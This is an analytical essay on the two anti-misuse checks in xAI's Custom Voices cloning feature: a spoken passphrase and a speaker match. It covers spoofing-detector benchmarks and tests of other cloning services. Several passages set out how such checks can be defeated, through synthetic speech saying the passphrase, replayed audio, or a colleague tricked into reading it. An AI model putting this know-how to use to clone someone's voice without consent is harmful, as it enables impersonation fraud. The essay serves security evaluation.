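# Anti-misuse verification in xAI's Custom Voices

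## What Custom Voices is and what its two checks do

Custom Voices is a voice-cloning feature that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, released around 1 May 2026. A customer supplies a recording of up to two minutes, and the software builds a synthetic version of the recorded voice that can speak any text. The customer first has to read a passphrase aloud, and software compares the voice that read it with the voice in the recording. xAI says nobody can get someone else's voice past these two checks. Social Media Today, a trade publication, commented at launch that it "remains to be seen how that works in practice", and expected some misuse despite the checks.

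The company's pages now use the name SpaceXSI, though its programming interface is still called the xAI API. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) reports that Musk promised the change in October 2026.

### Voice cloning and the software around it

Text-to-speech software turns written text into spoken audio, usually in a voice the customer picks from a fixed list. Speech-to-text software transcribes recordings. xAI sells both, along with a speech-to-speech product, in which a model responds aloud to what a caller says. Companies use this kind of product to run telephone support.

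Voice cloning uses a recording of a person, called the reference recording, to make a model that speaks any text in that person's voice. A clone is both useful and dangerous because it can say things the person never said. From two minutes of speech, a customer can produce a whole audiobook or a fake confession.

In its developer documentation, also titled *Custom Voices*, xAI tells customers that the model copies a speaker's delivery as well as the pitch and colour of their voice. Someone who sounds like they are reading a script will get a clone that sounds the same, so xAI advises customers to record the sort of speech they want back. For a customer support voice, that means realistic exchanges with greetings, holds and sign-offs; for an audiobook voice, it means a few paragraphs of prose read at the intended pace. The clone also reproduces faults in the recording, such as echo from bare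 walls, the thump of a "p" spoken too close to the microphone and the hum of an air conditioner.

### Launch, uses and price

xAI released Custom Voices soon after three other voice products. Its *Release Notes* list speech-to-speech in December 2025, text-to-speech on 16 March 2026, speech-to-text on 15 April and Custom Voices on 1 May. Other sources differ by a day. Build Fast with AI, a site with programming tutorials, gives 2 May. In a VentureBeat article of 1 May, *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*, Carl Franzen (2026) wrote that xAI had shipped the feature "last night", which would be 30 April. The company's own date is the best to use, and Franzen's account fits it well enough if the release went out late in the evening of 30 April in the US.

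The launch announcement, *Custom Voices*, suggests several uses. A business could give its support line one recognisable voice, a podcaster could narrate episodes without recording them, and a game studio could voice its characters without booking studio time for every line. xAI also proposes delivering a chief executive's keynote in several languages and making voices for people who have lost the ability to speak. But someone who can no longer speak cannot read the passphrase aloud, so the feature as xAI describes it helps only people who expect to lose their voice and clone it beforehand. The passphrase is a smaller obstacle for the keynote, though the chief executive would still have to read it in person.

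A team can clone up to 30 voices for free and then pays the ordinary rate for the speech it generates. Franzen gave the launch price of text-to-speech as $4.20 per million characters and roughly equated 1,000 characters with a minute of audio, so a minute of speech in a cloned voice cost less than half a cent. Franzen's figures for ElevenLabs, an established voice-cloning company, were about 18 to 30 cents per minute. Speech-to-speech costs more, starting at $0.05 per minute at launch. By October 2026 the rate was $0.08, as Levytam (2026) reported in *Grok Voice 3.0 Launches With Improved Call Handling and Sub-Second Latency*. At that rate, an hour of live conversation in a cloned voice costs $4.80. These prices will not deter many abusers, so preventing misuse depends more on the two checks.

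xAI offers the feature only in the United States, and not in Illinois. The documentation gives no reason for the exception; Franzen put it down to rules on biometrics and privacy.

### How much audio a clone needs

xAI's own pages give several answers. The announcement opens with "a few seconds of audio" and further down asks for about a minute of natural speech. The product page, *Clone your voice*, asks for two minutes. In the documentation, xAI warns that clips under 30 seconds may lack detail and recommends 90 to 120 seconds.

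Most of the disagreement goes away once acceptance and quality come apart. For files that customers send through the programming interface, the documentation sets no minimum length and a maximum of 120 seconds, so a clip of a few seconds will produce a clone of some sort. A good clone takes a minute and a half or more. (Franzen described the reference clip as one "as short as 120 seconds", which turns the maximum into a minimum.)

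The figure matters for misuse because short clips of other people are easy to find. A stranger can get a few seconds of almost anyone's speech from a voicemail greeting, but two clean minutes without music or a second speaker are harder to find for a private person. This scarcity gives private people a little protection, but it gives public figures such as politicians and podcasters almost none.

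### From recording to finished voice

Suppose a podcaster in Ohio wants to clone her own voice. She signs in to the console, xAI's website for developers, where most customers create voices. She provides a reference recording by talking into her browser for a minute or two or, according to the product page, by uploading an existing recording. She also makes a short passphrase recording by reading aloud a passphrase shown on the screen. Software runs the two checks and builds the clone. xAI says the whole process takes under two minutes.

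The finished voice appears as a card in the console, and she can copy its eight-character code from the card's menu. She can use this code in a program in place of the name of a built-in xAI voice, and the program will speak in her voice. Only members of her team can use the voice. If she deletes it, xAI's system also deletes the reference recording, and any program that still tries to use the voice gets an error.

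Customers on an Enterprise plan have another route, the Enterprise create endpoint, a programming interface to which they send an audio file directly.

xAI wrote in its announcement that "You can't clone a voice from a pre-existing recording", which is hard to reconcile with the upload option, since any uploaded file existed before the upload. xAI may have launched with live recording only and added uploads later. Or it may have meant that a recording is not enough by itself, because someone with the same voice must also read the passphrase. The second reading is more useful because it describes what the checks could achieve for an uploaded file, but it means xAI is promising less than its sentence suggests.

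Franzen used the console to read aloud several passages of unrelated dialogue, and the tool returned a voice that Franzen found "eerily identical" to the original. It pronounced new words as Franzen would have when reading from a script. This is one person's judgement, by ear, of the quality of one clone. Franzen did not describe the passphrase step or report any attempt to clone somebody else. Still, the trial suggests that a clone made without permission could be good enough to fool people who know the speaker.

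### The two checks

xAI calls the procedure a "two-stage verification process" and states that every custom voice goes through it before the system creates the voice.

The first stage is the passphrase check. xAI's speech-to-text software transcribes the passphrase recording while the user is speaking, and the system compares the transcript with the words displayed on the screen. If they match, the user may go on. xAI describes this as "confirming intent and presence", and elsewhere in the same announcement as a way to verify consent and confirm identity. The check can directly establish only that the audio it received contained the right phrase. Concluding that a willing person was at the microphone requires further assumptions, and identifying that person requires still more.

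The announcement illustrates the step with the phrase "My voice is my key", while the product page uses a string of six unrelated nouns, beginning with "lantern" and "river". Such a string is much less likely than an ordinary sentence to turn up in an old interview, but xAI does not explain how the system chooses its words or whether each user gets new ones.

The second stage, the speaker match, compares the voices in the two recordings regardless of the words spoken. For each recording, the software computes a speaker embedding, a list of numbers calculated so that recordings of the same voice get similar lists, and then compares the two lists. xAI describes the purpose as confirming that the recordings "belong to the same person". Systems of this kind normally compute a single similarity score and accept the pair if the score is above a threshold. If xAI's system works this way, a pass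 means that the two recordings sound similar enough to exceed the threshold. xAI's description includes no step that compares either recording with a sample that xAI knows to come from a particular named person.

Each check is meant to stop a misuse that the other would miss. With the passphrase check alone, a user could read the phrase in his own voice and then submit a recording of his neighbour. The speaker match is meant to catch this, because the two voices differ. If the speaker match were the only check, he could submit two old clips of the neighbour, which would match each other. The passphrase is meant to prevent this, since the neighbour has probably never been recorded saying those words. If the neighbour agrees to the clone, she can read the phrase herself and should pass both checks.

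xAI needs the second check only because its system uses two separate recordings. In *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a demonstration from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, the speaker reads a consent phrase and the model learns the voice from that same audio. No separate check is needed to show that the person who agreed is the person in the recording, but the model has only as much speech to learn from as the consent phrase provides. xAI wants up to two minutes of expressive speech, far more than a passphrase can supply, so it needs a way to check that the same person speaks in both recordings.

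### What xAI has not disclosed

The announcement, the product page and the documentation, which xAI last updated on 15 October 2026, explain the order of the steps and little else. They leave out most of what an outsider would need in order to estimate how often the checks fail:

- The embedding model. Some models separate similar voices much better than others, and xAI does not name the one it uses.
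- The threshold. A high one keeps out more impostors but also turns away more rightful owners, for instance someone who has a cold or who recorded the two clips on different microphones. Where xAI has struck this balance is unknown.
- Error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of attempts with the wrong speaker that a system lets through, and the false rejection rate is the share of attempts with the right speaker that it turns away. xAI publishes neither. Its statement that "you can't clone someone else's voice" amounts to claiming a false acceptance rate of zero, with no test results behind it.
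- Spoofing detection, meaning software that tries to tell live human speech from replayed or synthetic speech. xAI mentions none. The system may include some, but the description of the two checks does not depend on it.
- Limits on repeated attempts.

The number of attempts allowed can matter as much as the error rates. If the false acceptance rate were 1 per cent, an invented figure, a single attempt with the wrong voice would succeed one time in a hundred. Over twenty independent attempts, the probability of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 per cent. The true figure would probably be lower because real attempts are not independent, and a voice that scores badly against another will tend to keep scoring badly. Still, a published error rate would mean little without the number of attempts allowed.

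xAI may have sound reasons for keeping some of this private. An exact threshold, or the name of the embedding model, could help someone who wanted to test forgeries before submitting them. That argument is much weaker for error rates, which would let customers, and people who worry about being cloned, judge the checks while giving an attacker very little to work with.

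## Three views of how well the checks work

People who wrote about Custom Voices in its first days had little to go on except xAI's own description, and they interpreted it differently. xAI says the checks prevent anyone from cloning another person's voice. Several commentators think the checks will stop casual abusers but could let others through. A more resigned view is that the checks hardly matter, because voice cloning is spreading anyway.

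### xAI's claim that only the owner can clone a voice

xAI states its position without qualification. Its launch announcement rules out cloning a pre-existing recording or another person's voice, and in August 2026 xAI was still telling customers on its product page that "Only you can clone your voice". In The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech*, a news report on the launch, the claim became that the setup makes such cloning "impossible".

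The case for the claim depends on the two checks working together. If only the living speaker can supply words that xAI has just put on the screen, and the speaker match ties that person to the reference recording, then nobody can clone a voice without its owner's participation. Someone with an hour of a senator's speeches could not clone the senator's voice, because the senator would not be there to read the words.

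Hugging Face argues that, in its consent-phrase demonstration, the developer turns consent from a principle into a condition that the software enforces, and each clone leaves a record that others can audit. If this reasoning holds, xAI does not have to rely on its customers' honesty. But Hugging Face calls the idea "one possible answer" to the problem, a much more modest claim than xAI's "can't".

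The most favorable independent opinion came from a user. In *xAI voice cloning API*, Wheeler (2026) described cloning a voice, writing the code to use it and drafting the blog post about it in less than an hour. Wheeler thought xAI "did something smart" by making users read its prompts live, and concluded that cloning somebody else's voice is "pretty hard", but did not report trying to get past the checks.

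Part of Wheeler's reasoning may also be out of date. Wheeler wrote on 4 May that the tool did not accept pre-recorded audio. A day earlier, Build Fast with AI's *xAI Voice Cloning API* (2026) had listed the same restriction as a drawback for people who already have good studio recordings of themselves. The two accounts suggest that xAI began with live recording only and added the upload option later, which would make xAI's sentence about pre-existing recordings more accurate in May than it is now.

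### A barrier that stops some people

A Build Fast with AI tutorial repeats, without qualification, xAI's claim that users cannot clone someone else's voice. Elsewhere in the tutorial, however, the checks are, in the author's opinion, "a reasonable baseline safeguard" that won't stop all abuse. The author compares them with services that only ask the user to accept terms or tick a box. A user can easily lie when ticking a box, whereas Custom Voices requires audio that a person without the speaker's help may be unable to supply.

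Social Media Today agrees that the process "isn't foolproof", though it does not say how the checks might fail. It also asks what happens to a voice when the employee who recorded it leaves the business.

S5 Labs, a technology firm, gives the fullest version of this view in its commentary *xAI Ships Grok 4.3 and Custom Voices* (2026). It argues that a live reading proves the user has access to the living speaker as well as to a recording. This should stop most casual misuse, such as cloning a celebrity from a YouTube clip or a politician from footage of a speech, but not misuse by people with access to the speaker, such as a family member, an executive's assistant or a stalker. S5 Labs says xAI is betting that the benefits of cloning justify the remaining risk. It considers the bet defensible and expects the first real test when somebody traces a high-profile fraud to a voice made with xAI's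 software.

S5 Labs describes the passphrase as randomly generated, which xAI has not said, and assumes that only the living speaker can produce it in the right voice. If it is wrong about either, some of the strangers with YouTube clips also get through.

Even so, the argument is more useful than a general statement that no safeguard is perfect, because S5 Labs at least predicts who will fail and who will succeed. A single clone of an unwilling person would refute xAI's universal claim, while "reasonable but not foolproof" is almost impossible to refute because it fits any result between total success and total failure.

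S5 Labs' prediction also shows why a count of blocked attempts could mislead. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people want to clone someone's voice without permission. Ninety have only recordings, and ten have access to the person. If S5 Labs is right, the checks could stop 90 per cent of the attempts. But the remaining ten people would include the stalkers and the dishonest assistants, who know their victims and may do more harm per clone than a stranger who clones a celebrity's voice as a joke.

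### Cloning is spreading anyway

One view is that the error rates of xAI's two checks are irrelevant, because the checks prevent harm only when someone they turn away gives up or has to settle for a clone too poor to deceive anyone. If that person can make an equally good clone with another tool the same afternoon, the refusal has only prevented the use of xAI's product.

Social Media Today comes close to this position. It argues that AI tools will inevitably produce more deepfakes (convincing fake recordings or images of real people), and that in this sense Custom Voices adds no major new risk. S5 Labs tells developers that voice cloning is "now a commodity".

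The resignation has some history behind it. Two years before the launch, Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reported that some of the most popular cloning tools let users impersonate politicians. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reported a case in which families were advised to agree on a safe word. A safe word protects a family whichever software the scammers use, while a check inside one company's product covers only that product.

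The argument holds only if the alternatives are about as convincing, cheap and easy to use as xAI's clones, and none of these writers compares them on those points.

Social Media Today suggests that if voice cloning is inevitable, the best available outcome is for the big technology platforms to adopt some form of verification. It allows that xAI could even claim to improve safety by making sure that a real person supplied and approved the recording.

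### The missing test results

Chatly, an AI app with a news page, made the most specific complaint about the launch. It pointed out that xAI had published no false acceptance rates, spoofing measures or red-team results. A red team attacks a company's system at the company's request, to find weaknesses before others do. Chatly concluded that outside researchers had not tested the security claims.

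*xAI's Voice Cloning API Redefines Rapid Speech Synthesis*, a commentary from AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, adds that xAI keeps its audit logs private. It also reports that experts want stronger identity checks. The commentary is weak evidence because it doesn't name these experts and carries a notice that some of its content may be AI-generated.

xAI may have tested the checks thoroughly and kept the results private. Chatly's complaint stands either way, and it counts against the moderate view as well as against xAI's. Without a false acceptance rate, nobody outside the company can tell a barrier that stops 99 impostors in 100 from one that stops 60, and both would fit the description "a reasonable baseline".

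### No outside tests and no known misuse

Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found no outside test of the two checks and no documented misuse of Custom Voices. The searches did not cover academic preprints, where researchers might well post such a test first. The closest equivalents are trials by Wheeler and by VentureBeat's Carl Franzen, who each cloned their own voice.

The absence of known misuse is some evidence that xAI's checks work. If the feature had let anyone clone any celebrity's voice from a video clip, people would probably have shown off the results within days, as they have with other AI tools.

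It is weak evidence about fraud, however, because a victim can seldom tell which software made a voice. A parent who hears a daughter crying on the phone can't know whether the clone came from xAI, a competitor or a free model on the scammer's own computer. Police may never find out either. S5 Labs expects somebody to trace a fraud to xAI, but such a fraud could already have happened without anyone tracing it.

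*X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026 over sexual images that xAI's chatbot, Grok, had generated of people who had not consented. The states allege, among other things, that the company misled consumers about the safety of its AI products. The suits concern images, so they are not evidence that the voice checks fail. But users had made millions of those images with a tool built into X, a public social network, so the harm and its source were easy to see. A cloned voice in a private phone call leaves far less evidence for reporters or prosecutors to find.

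By a rough calculation, seven months without reports of misuse should only slightly raise a reader's confidence that the checks work. Suppose the reader starts out thinking it equally likely that the checks work and that they sometimes fail. If they work, there will certainly be no reports. If they sometimes fail, there might still be a 70 per cent chance of no reports, because a voice is hard to trace. The probability that the checks work then rises from 50 per cent to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.7), or about 59 per cent. The 70 per cent is a guess, and a reader who thinks that journalists would have caught most failures would use a lower figure and become more confident that the checks work.

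### What xAI's terms allow testers to do

Outside tests may also be absent because xAI's contracts discourage them. Business customers were under a direct ban when Custom Voices launched. The 12 May version of xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for enterprise customers forbade them to use any tools to "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services". The same ban was already in xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025), dated June of that year, so xAI did not write it with voice cloning in mind.

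xAI's current enterprise terms, the *Terms of Service* (2026) of 27 October, no longer contain the ban. xAI removed it sometime in the five and a half months between the two versions. Two other restrictions remain, and together they cover much of what the ban covered.

The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, applies to everyone who uses xAI's services and is part of the enterprise terms. It prohibits users from circumventing safeguards unless they belong to an official red team or have xAI's "official written consent". An earlier version required only xAI's "official blessing". The policy also prohibits deceptively impersonating a real person, so a customer who uses a voice clone for fraud breaks the contract even if the checks miss it.

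The other restriction is on publishing results. Under both the May and the October terms, "performance information relating to the Services" is confidential, and customers may share it only with people who need to know it, such as employees and advisers. xAI exempts information that a customer develops independently, so a customer who had measured an error rate could argue that the figure was exempt. But the exemption applies only if the customer used no confidential information, and xAI also classes its technology as confidential. A cautious researcher would want a lawyer's opinion before publishing.

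The October terms generally cap each side's liability at the previous twelve months' fees, but the cap does not apply to a customer's duty to follow the use policy or to either side's duty of confidentiality. A small research group could therefore, in principle, owe far more than it had ever paid xAI.

In practice, the restrictions most limit testing for false acceptances, which are the most important errors to measure. A customer can learn something about false rejections through ordinary use, by cloning a consenting person's voice on different days and microphones and counting the refusals. To measure false acceptances, a tester has to submit pairs of recordings from different people and see whether any pass. Even if every speaker has agreed to take part, xAI could treat this as an attempt to circumvent a safeguard, so the tester would need xAI's written consent first.

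The terms deter people who would report what they found, but not fraudsters, who have already decided to break the rules. A journalist or an academic might test the checks anyway, or get xAI's permission, so the terms do not fully explain why no results have appeared. But they make the lack of published failures less reassuring than it would be for a product that anyone was free to test.

### Where the views part

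The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. Does a recording of the right words show that the speaker was present and agreed to the clone?
2. Does a match between two recordings show whose voice they contain?
3. Does every route to a cloned voice, including the Enterprise create endpoint, go through both checks?
4. Can someone whom xAI turns away get an equally good clone elsewhere?

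## Does reading a passphrase show that the speaker is present and agrees?

xAI says the passphrase check verifies "consent and presence". To do that, it must establish that a living person spoke the right words just then and had agreed to the clone. Software can test the words directly, but to establish presence it must also tell live speech from replayed and synthetic speech. Agreement depends on what the speaker knew and wanted, and the sound of a few words is very little evidence of either.

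### Matching speech to a phrase

To compare the transcript with the phrase on the screen, a matching program usually removes differences that nobody can hear, such as capital letters and commas, then lines up the two texts and counts the wrong, missing or extra words. The word error rate is that count divided by the number of words in the phrase. If the screen shows "copper meadow harbor pine" and the transcript has "metal" instead of "meadow", the error rate is 25 per cent. The program accepts the reading if the rate is below some limit. xAI has not published its limit, or said whether it compares whole words or smaller units such as letters or sounds.

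A limit of zero wrong words would turn away many honest users, because speech-to-text software makes mistakes. If the software gets each word right 97 per cent of the time (an invented figure), it will get all six words of a phrase right 0.97⁶ of the time, or about 83 per cent, and about one honest reader in six will have to try again. If the system allows one wrong word, only about one in eighty will have to.

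Some speakers would fail more often than others, because transcription software makes more mistakes with accents that were rare in its training data, in noisy rooms, and with slurred or halting speech. A strict limit would turn away many of the people who want a clone because they expect to lose their voice, since their speech may already be hard to transcribe. Failures would also depend on the words chosen, since "pair" and "pear" sound identical, while few words sound like "lantern".

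### Why the phrase should be unpredictable

Tolerating a wrong word would be risky if it let old recordings through, which depends on how many different phrases the system can show.

If a system draws six words at random from a list of 2,048, there are 2,048⁶ possible phrases, or about 74 billion billion. (xAI has not said whether it uses a list, so the size is only an example.) At 150 words a minute, 1,000 hours of a public figure's recorded speech contain about nine million runs of six consecutive words. The chance that any of them matches the phrase on the screen is at most about one in eight trillion. If the system allows one wrong word, each run can match up to 12,283 different phrases, and the chance rises to about one in 670 million. Allowing one wrong word therefore weakens the check very little, and an archive of someone's speeches is practically useless for finding a passage that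 would pass.

A fixed phrase would not protect against prepared recordings. If every user had to say "My voice is my key", an impostor could prepare the audio before opening the console and reuse one suitable recording indefinitely. Anyone who had cloned their own voice would already have recorded the phrase, so an impostor could use a leaked copy of that clip. A pool of 100 stock sentences would be only a little better. A prepared recording would match one session in a hundred, and if users could request unlimited new phrases, an impostor could keep asking until the right one appeared.

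The strength of the check depends heavily on whether users see a fixed sentence or fresh random words. The launch announcement showed a fixed sentence, but in August 2026 the product page, xAI's *Clone your voice from 2 minutes of audio*, showed six nouns, which suggests random words. xAI may have replaced one with the other in between, or a designer may have made up both examples for display, so neither picture proves what users see in the console. A customer could start the process twice to check whether the phrase changes, but this wouldn't reveal how large the pool is or how soon an unused phrase expires.

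### Correct words from a synthetic voice

The arithmetic about old recordings doesn't account for text-to-speech software, which can speak any phrase, including one that appeared on a screen a moment ago. A transcript of synthetic speech looks the same as a transcript of human speech, so an unpredictable phrase can rule out audio recorded before the session but can't show that a person is speaking.

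Passing the passphrase check is not, by itself, evidence that a person was present. A synthetic voice could still fail the full procedure, because the passphrase recording must also resemble the reference recording closely enough to pass the speaker match.

Spoofing detection is meant to give a reason to believe that a recording is genuine. Developers train a classifier on many genuine and fake recordings to score how likely a new recording is to be genuine. Synthetic speech often carries traces of the software that made it, such as small irregularities in the sound wave that a human throat would not produce. Replayed speech can carry different traces, left by the loudspeaker and the room where it was re-recorded. A detector that is good at finding one kind of trace may be poor at finding the other, so researchers have often tested the two separately.

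### How well detectors work on familiar fakes

Most studies summarise a detector's performance with its equal error rate. *VoxENES 2026* (2026), a benchmark of recent speech generators, defines this as the error rate at the threshold where the false acceptance and false rejection rates are equal. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 5 per cent accepts five in a hundred fakes and rejects five in a hundred genuine recordings.

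The main public test is ASVspoof, a series of challenges in which research teams compete to detect fake speech. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which the organisers made much harder than the earlier ones. It drew on a collection of more than 4,000 people recorded on all sorts of devices, whereas previous editions had used about 100 speakers recorded in a room without echoes. Volunteers built the fakes and improved them by testing them against practice detectors. The final test contained 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes made by 16 methods that the competitors had not seen.

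Both baseline detectors did badly, although they had done well in earlier years. The best competitors did far better, especially those allowed to start from large speech models trained on outside data. Commercial detectors have since lowered the error rate further, according to leaderboard results collected in *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), a November paper on a new commercial detector.

| Detector | Results from | Equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 |
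|---|---|---|
| RawNet2 (baseline) | 2024 | 36.04% |
| AASIST (baseline) | 2024 | 29.12% |
| Best entry using only the challenge's data | 2024 | 8.61% |
| Reality Defender | 2024 | 5.5% |
| Best entry using outside data | 2024 | 2.59% |
| Hiya | 2026 | 0.79% |
| Whispeak V2 | 2026 | 0.71% |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | 2026 | 0.45% |
| Modulate VELMA-2 | 2026 | 0.38% |

Neural Defend's own detector misclassified about one in 1,300 recordings, and the rate was similar for audio sent over WhatsApp or a mobile call. If xAI ran an equally accurate detector on passphrase recordings, and impostors used only the kinds of generator in the benchmark, very few fakes would pass.

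One reason not to apply these rates to a working product is that ASVspoof 5 covers synthetic and converted speech but not recordings replayed through a loudspeaker, which were a separate task in the 2021 edition. A low score on it is therefore little evidence of how well a system detects replayed recordings.

Researchers also calculate the equal error rate after the test, when they know which recordings were fake, whereas a company has to choose its threshold beforehand. Wang and colleagues also scored each entry at a threshold fixed in advance, and the entry with the 2.59 per cent error rate accepted every fake at that threshold. Its scores separated real from fake speech very well but were on a different scale from the one the threshold assumed. The organisers had encouraged but not required teams to adjust their scales, and an engineer could correct this in an afternoon. It is harder to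 choose a threshold that will still be right when new generators appear.

The threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The organisers assumed that 5 per cent of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as harmful as rejecting a genuine speaker. Genuine recordings are then 19 times as common as fakes, so a percentage point of false rejections does 1.9 times as much harm as a percentage point of false acceptances. For a cloning service, a ratio of ten to one seems too low. Customers who are wrongly rejected can read the phrase again, but if the service wrongly clones a stranger's voice, that person's parent may lose their savings. At a ratio of 100 to 1, the 1.9 falls to 0.19, and the service should use a much stricter threshold and accept more complaints from honest customers.

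### The drop on unfamiliar generators

The third and most serious reason is that developers train detectors on the fakes they have collected, and an impostor may use a generator that produced none of them.

*Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) found that detectors that were almost perfect on the kinds of fake they had trained on had error rates about thirty times higher on speech from eight recent text-to-speech systems absent from their training data. The paper concludes that the detectors had mainly memorised statistical patterns of particular generators rather than learning what separates human from synthetic speech. If the error rate of the best detector in the table rose by the same factor, it would go from 0.38 per cent to about 11 per cent. Commercial developers train on more varied data, so the increase may well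 be smaller for their detectors, but their customers have no easy way to find out.

Detectors also do poorly on fakes collected outside the laboratory. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) discusses Deepfake-Eval-2024, a set of deepfakes gathered in 2024 from social media, detection platforms and public submissions. Leading audio detectors scored about half as high on this set as on earlier benchmarks. The score is the area under the curve, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen genuine recording above a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1, so halving a nearly perfect score leaves a detector hardly better than guessing.

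The problem remained in October 2026, when *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) tested detectors on several collections of fake speech and found that models with excellent results on one benchmark often suffer a "generalization collapse" in harder conditions. *Multi-Backbone Self-Supervised Ensembles for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes the ImageCLEF 2026 challenge, in which some teams built fakes of 16 speakers and earned points partly for evading detectors, while others had to recognise those fakes without knowing in advance how they were made.

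As a partial remedy, cloning companies can give detector companies samples of their own synthetic voices. ElevenLabs has given Reality Defender more than 295 hours of speech, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. xAI could also train a detector on its own voices, and the detector would probably become very good at recognising them. It would be less effective against a competitor's new model, and even less effective against a free model that somebody has modified at home.

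Some known weaknesses of synthetic-speech detectors matter less for a passphrase than for a phone call. Most detectors were trained on calm, scripted speech and do worse on laughter or whispering, but a passphrase only requires calm reading. Many also need the complete recording, which is a problem during a live conversation, but xAI's system could wait until the user has finished reading. The short length of the clip may be a bigger problem. Six words take about three seconds to say, and the two ASVspoof 5 baselines work on four-second inputs. The reference recording is much longer, but checking it would not help if it were a genuine recording of the victim and only the passphrase were synthetic.

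Adding a poorly suited detector can also achieve nothing. In a second ASVspoof 5 task, which combined speaker verification with spoofing detection, Wang and colleagues found that one baseline did about as well with random guesses as with its detector's output. A statement from xAI that it uses spoofing detection would be welcome, but it would be weak evidence that the detection works unless xAI also gave a measured error rate on generators outside the training data.

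### What Consumer Reports found at six other companies

Tests of other cloning services show how spoken checks fail. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, published an assessment of Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. Staff tried to clone a colleague's voice from existing recordings. According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, they also read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, which not every company answered.

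ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify relied on self-attestation, in which the user ticked a box or made a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. This gives no evidence that the speaker is present, and the only evidence that the speaker agrees is the word of the person who wants the clone.

Descript and Resemble AI did more, but both checks had weaknesses. Descript required a recording of a specific consent statement. IT Brew, a trade publication, reported that the investigators thought a synthetic voice could easily supply the statement, so the check could be passed without a person saying the words. Resemble AI required the user to record in real time, but its system accepted replayed audio, so the rule did not establish that anyone was speaking live. The resulting clone was not a "compelling" impersonation, however, and the rule may have reduced its quality without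 preventing the cloning.

News outlets count these results differently. NBC Miami says five of the six services, including Resemble AI, had safeguards that were easy to get around, and calls Descript's "somewhat effective". Consumer Reports credited both companies with making misuse harder because "imperfect safeguards are better than none", as quoted by Biometric Update. Making misuse harder is a much lower standard than xAI's claim that cloning another person's voice can't be done.

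Consumer Reports did not test xAI, whose feature came out more than a year later, and only some of the six results apply to it. The complaint about tick-boxes does not, since xAI requires audio of the right words. The weakness at Resemble AI would apply if xAI's phrase were fixed. If the phrase is new each time, an old recording fails because its transcript does not match, even if the system cannot recognise a loudspeaker. The weakness at Descript is the most relevant, because changing the phrase does not stop software from speaking it. The passphrase check as xAI describes it has this weakness too, though xAI may have added a detector for synthetic speech, and its speaker match may reject a synthetic voice that is not similar enough.

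Resemble AI now sells the detector that scored 0.45 per cent on ASVspoof 5. That benchmark has no replayed speech, so the score is not evidence that the company has fixed the problem Consumer Reports found.

A more recent test shows that xAI's transcript comparison is worth having. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, published a complaint against Speechify that UCLA law students had drafted for American regulators. By then Speechify was showing users a script to read aloud. Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026) reports that testers submitted a recording with different words and Speechify accepted it. The complaint argues that the script misled people, because a reasonable user would assume that the company checked the reading. The complaint was written to persuade, but the test was simple and its result is easy to repeat. If xAI's system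 works as xAI describes, it would have refused that recording.

### Presence without consent

If the phrase is random, the detector is excellent, and a living person read the words a moment ago, xAI has good evidence that the speaker was present but little evidence that they agreed to have their voice cloned.

Reading six unrelated nouns aloud does not express agreement to anything. "My voice is my key" does not mention cloning either, and it sounds more like a bank login. In the launch announcement, the caption beside it says to read the passphrase "to confirm your identity". Someone who saw only the caption and the phrase would reasonably conclude that they were proving who they were, and would have no reason to think they were letting anyone else speak in their voice.

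People often consent without saying so, and the setting makes their meaning clear. A patient who rolls up a sleeve in front of a nurse with a syringe has agreed to an injection. Similarly, a podcaster who signs in to the console, opens Custom Voices, records two minutes of speech and then reads a phrase on request is almost certainly trying to clone her own voice. Requiring a formal declaration from her would add a step without giving xAI any new information. Most customers are probably in her position, and for them xAI is right to treat the reading as a sign of intent.

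The reply works only if the person who reads the phrase also sees the screen. Suppose an office manager opens the console and asks a colleague to read six words aloud to test a microphone. The colleague is present and willing to read, but has not agreed to a voice clone. xAI uses "intent" and "consent" as if they meant the same thing, but here the manager intends to make the clone and the colleague is the one who would have to consent. The software receives the same audio as it would if the colleague had understood what the recording was for.

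Such deception requires access to the victim, which most strangers do not have, and the manager would also need a reference recording of the colleague's voice. People with that access are the ones S5 Labs expected to get past the checks. Better spoofing detection would not stop them, because the audio is genuine.

A phrase that mentioned cloning would make the deception harder, because the colleague would have to say out loud that the manager may make a copy of their voice, and would probably ask why. If the colleague later complained, a recording of an explicit agreement would also be better evidence. It would at least show what they had heard themselves say, while a recording of six nouns could not show what they had believed they were doing. xAI could keep the phrase unpredictable by putting a short sentence of consent before the random words. In 2025, Consumer Reports similarly recommended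 that companies require "unique audio consent statements", according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

Even an explicit statement of consent would not always show that the speaker freely agrees. A person can read it under pressure from an employer or a partner, and software cannot detect that pressure if the voice is steady. Consent may also cover only some uses, which a single reading does not record. An actor who agrees to be the voice of a company's support line has not agreed to read its political advertisements. The passphrase check happens once, before the clone exists, and the actor has no part in choosing what the clone says afterwards.

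## Does a matching voice show whose voice it is?

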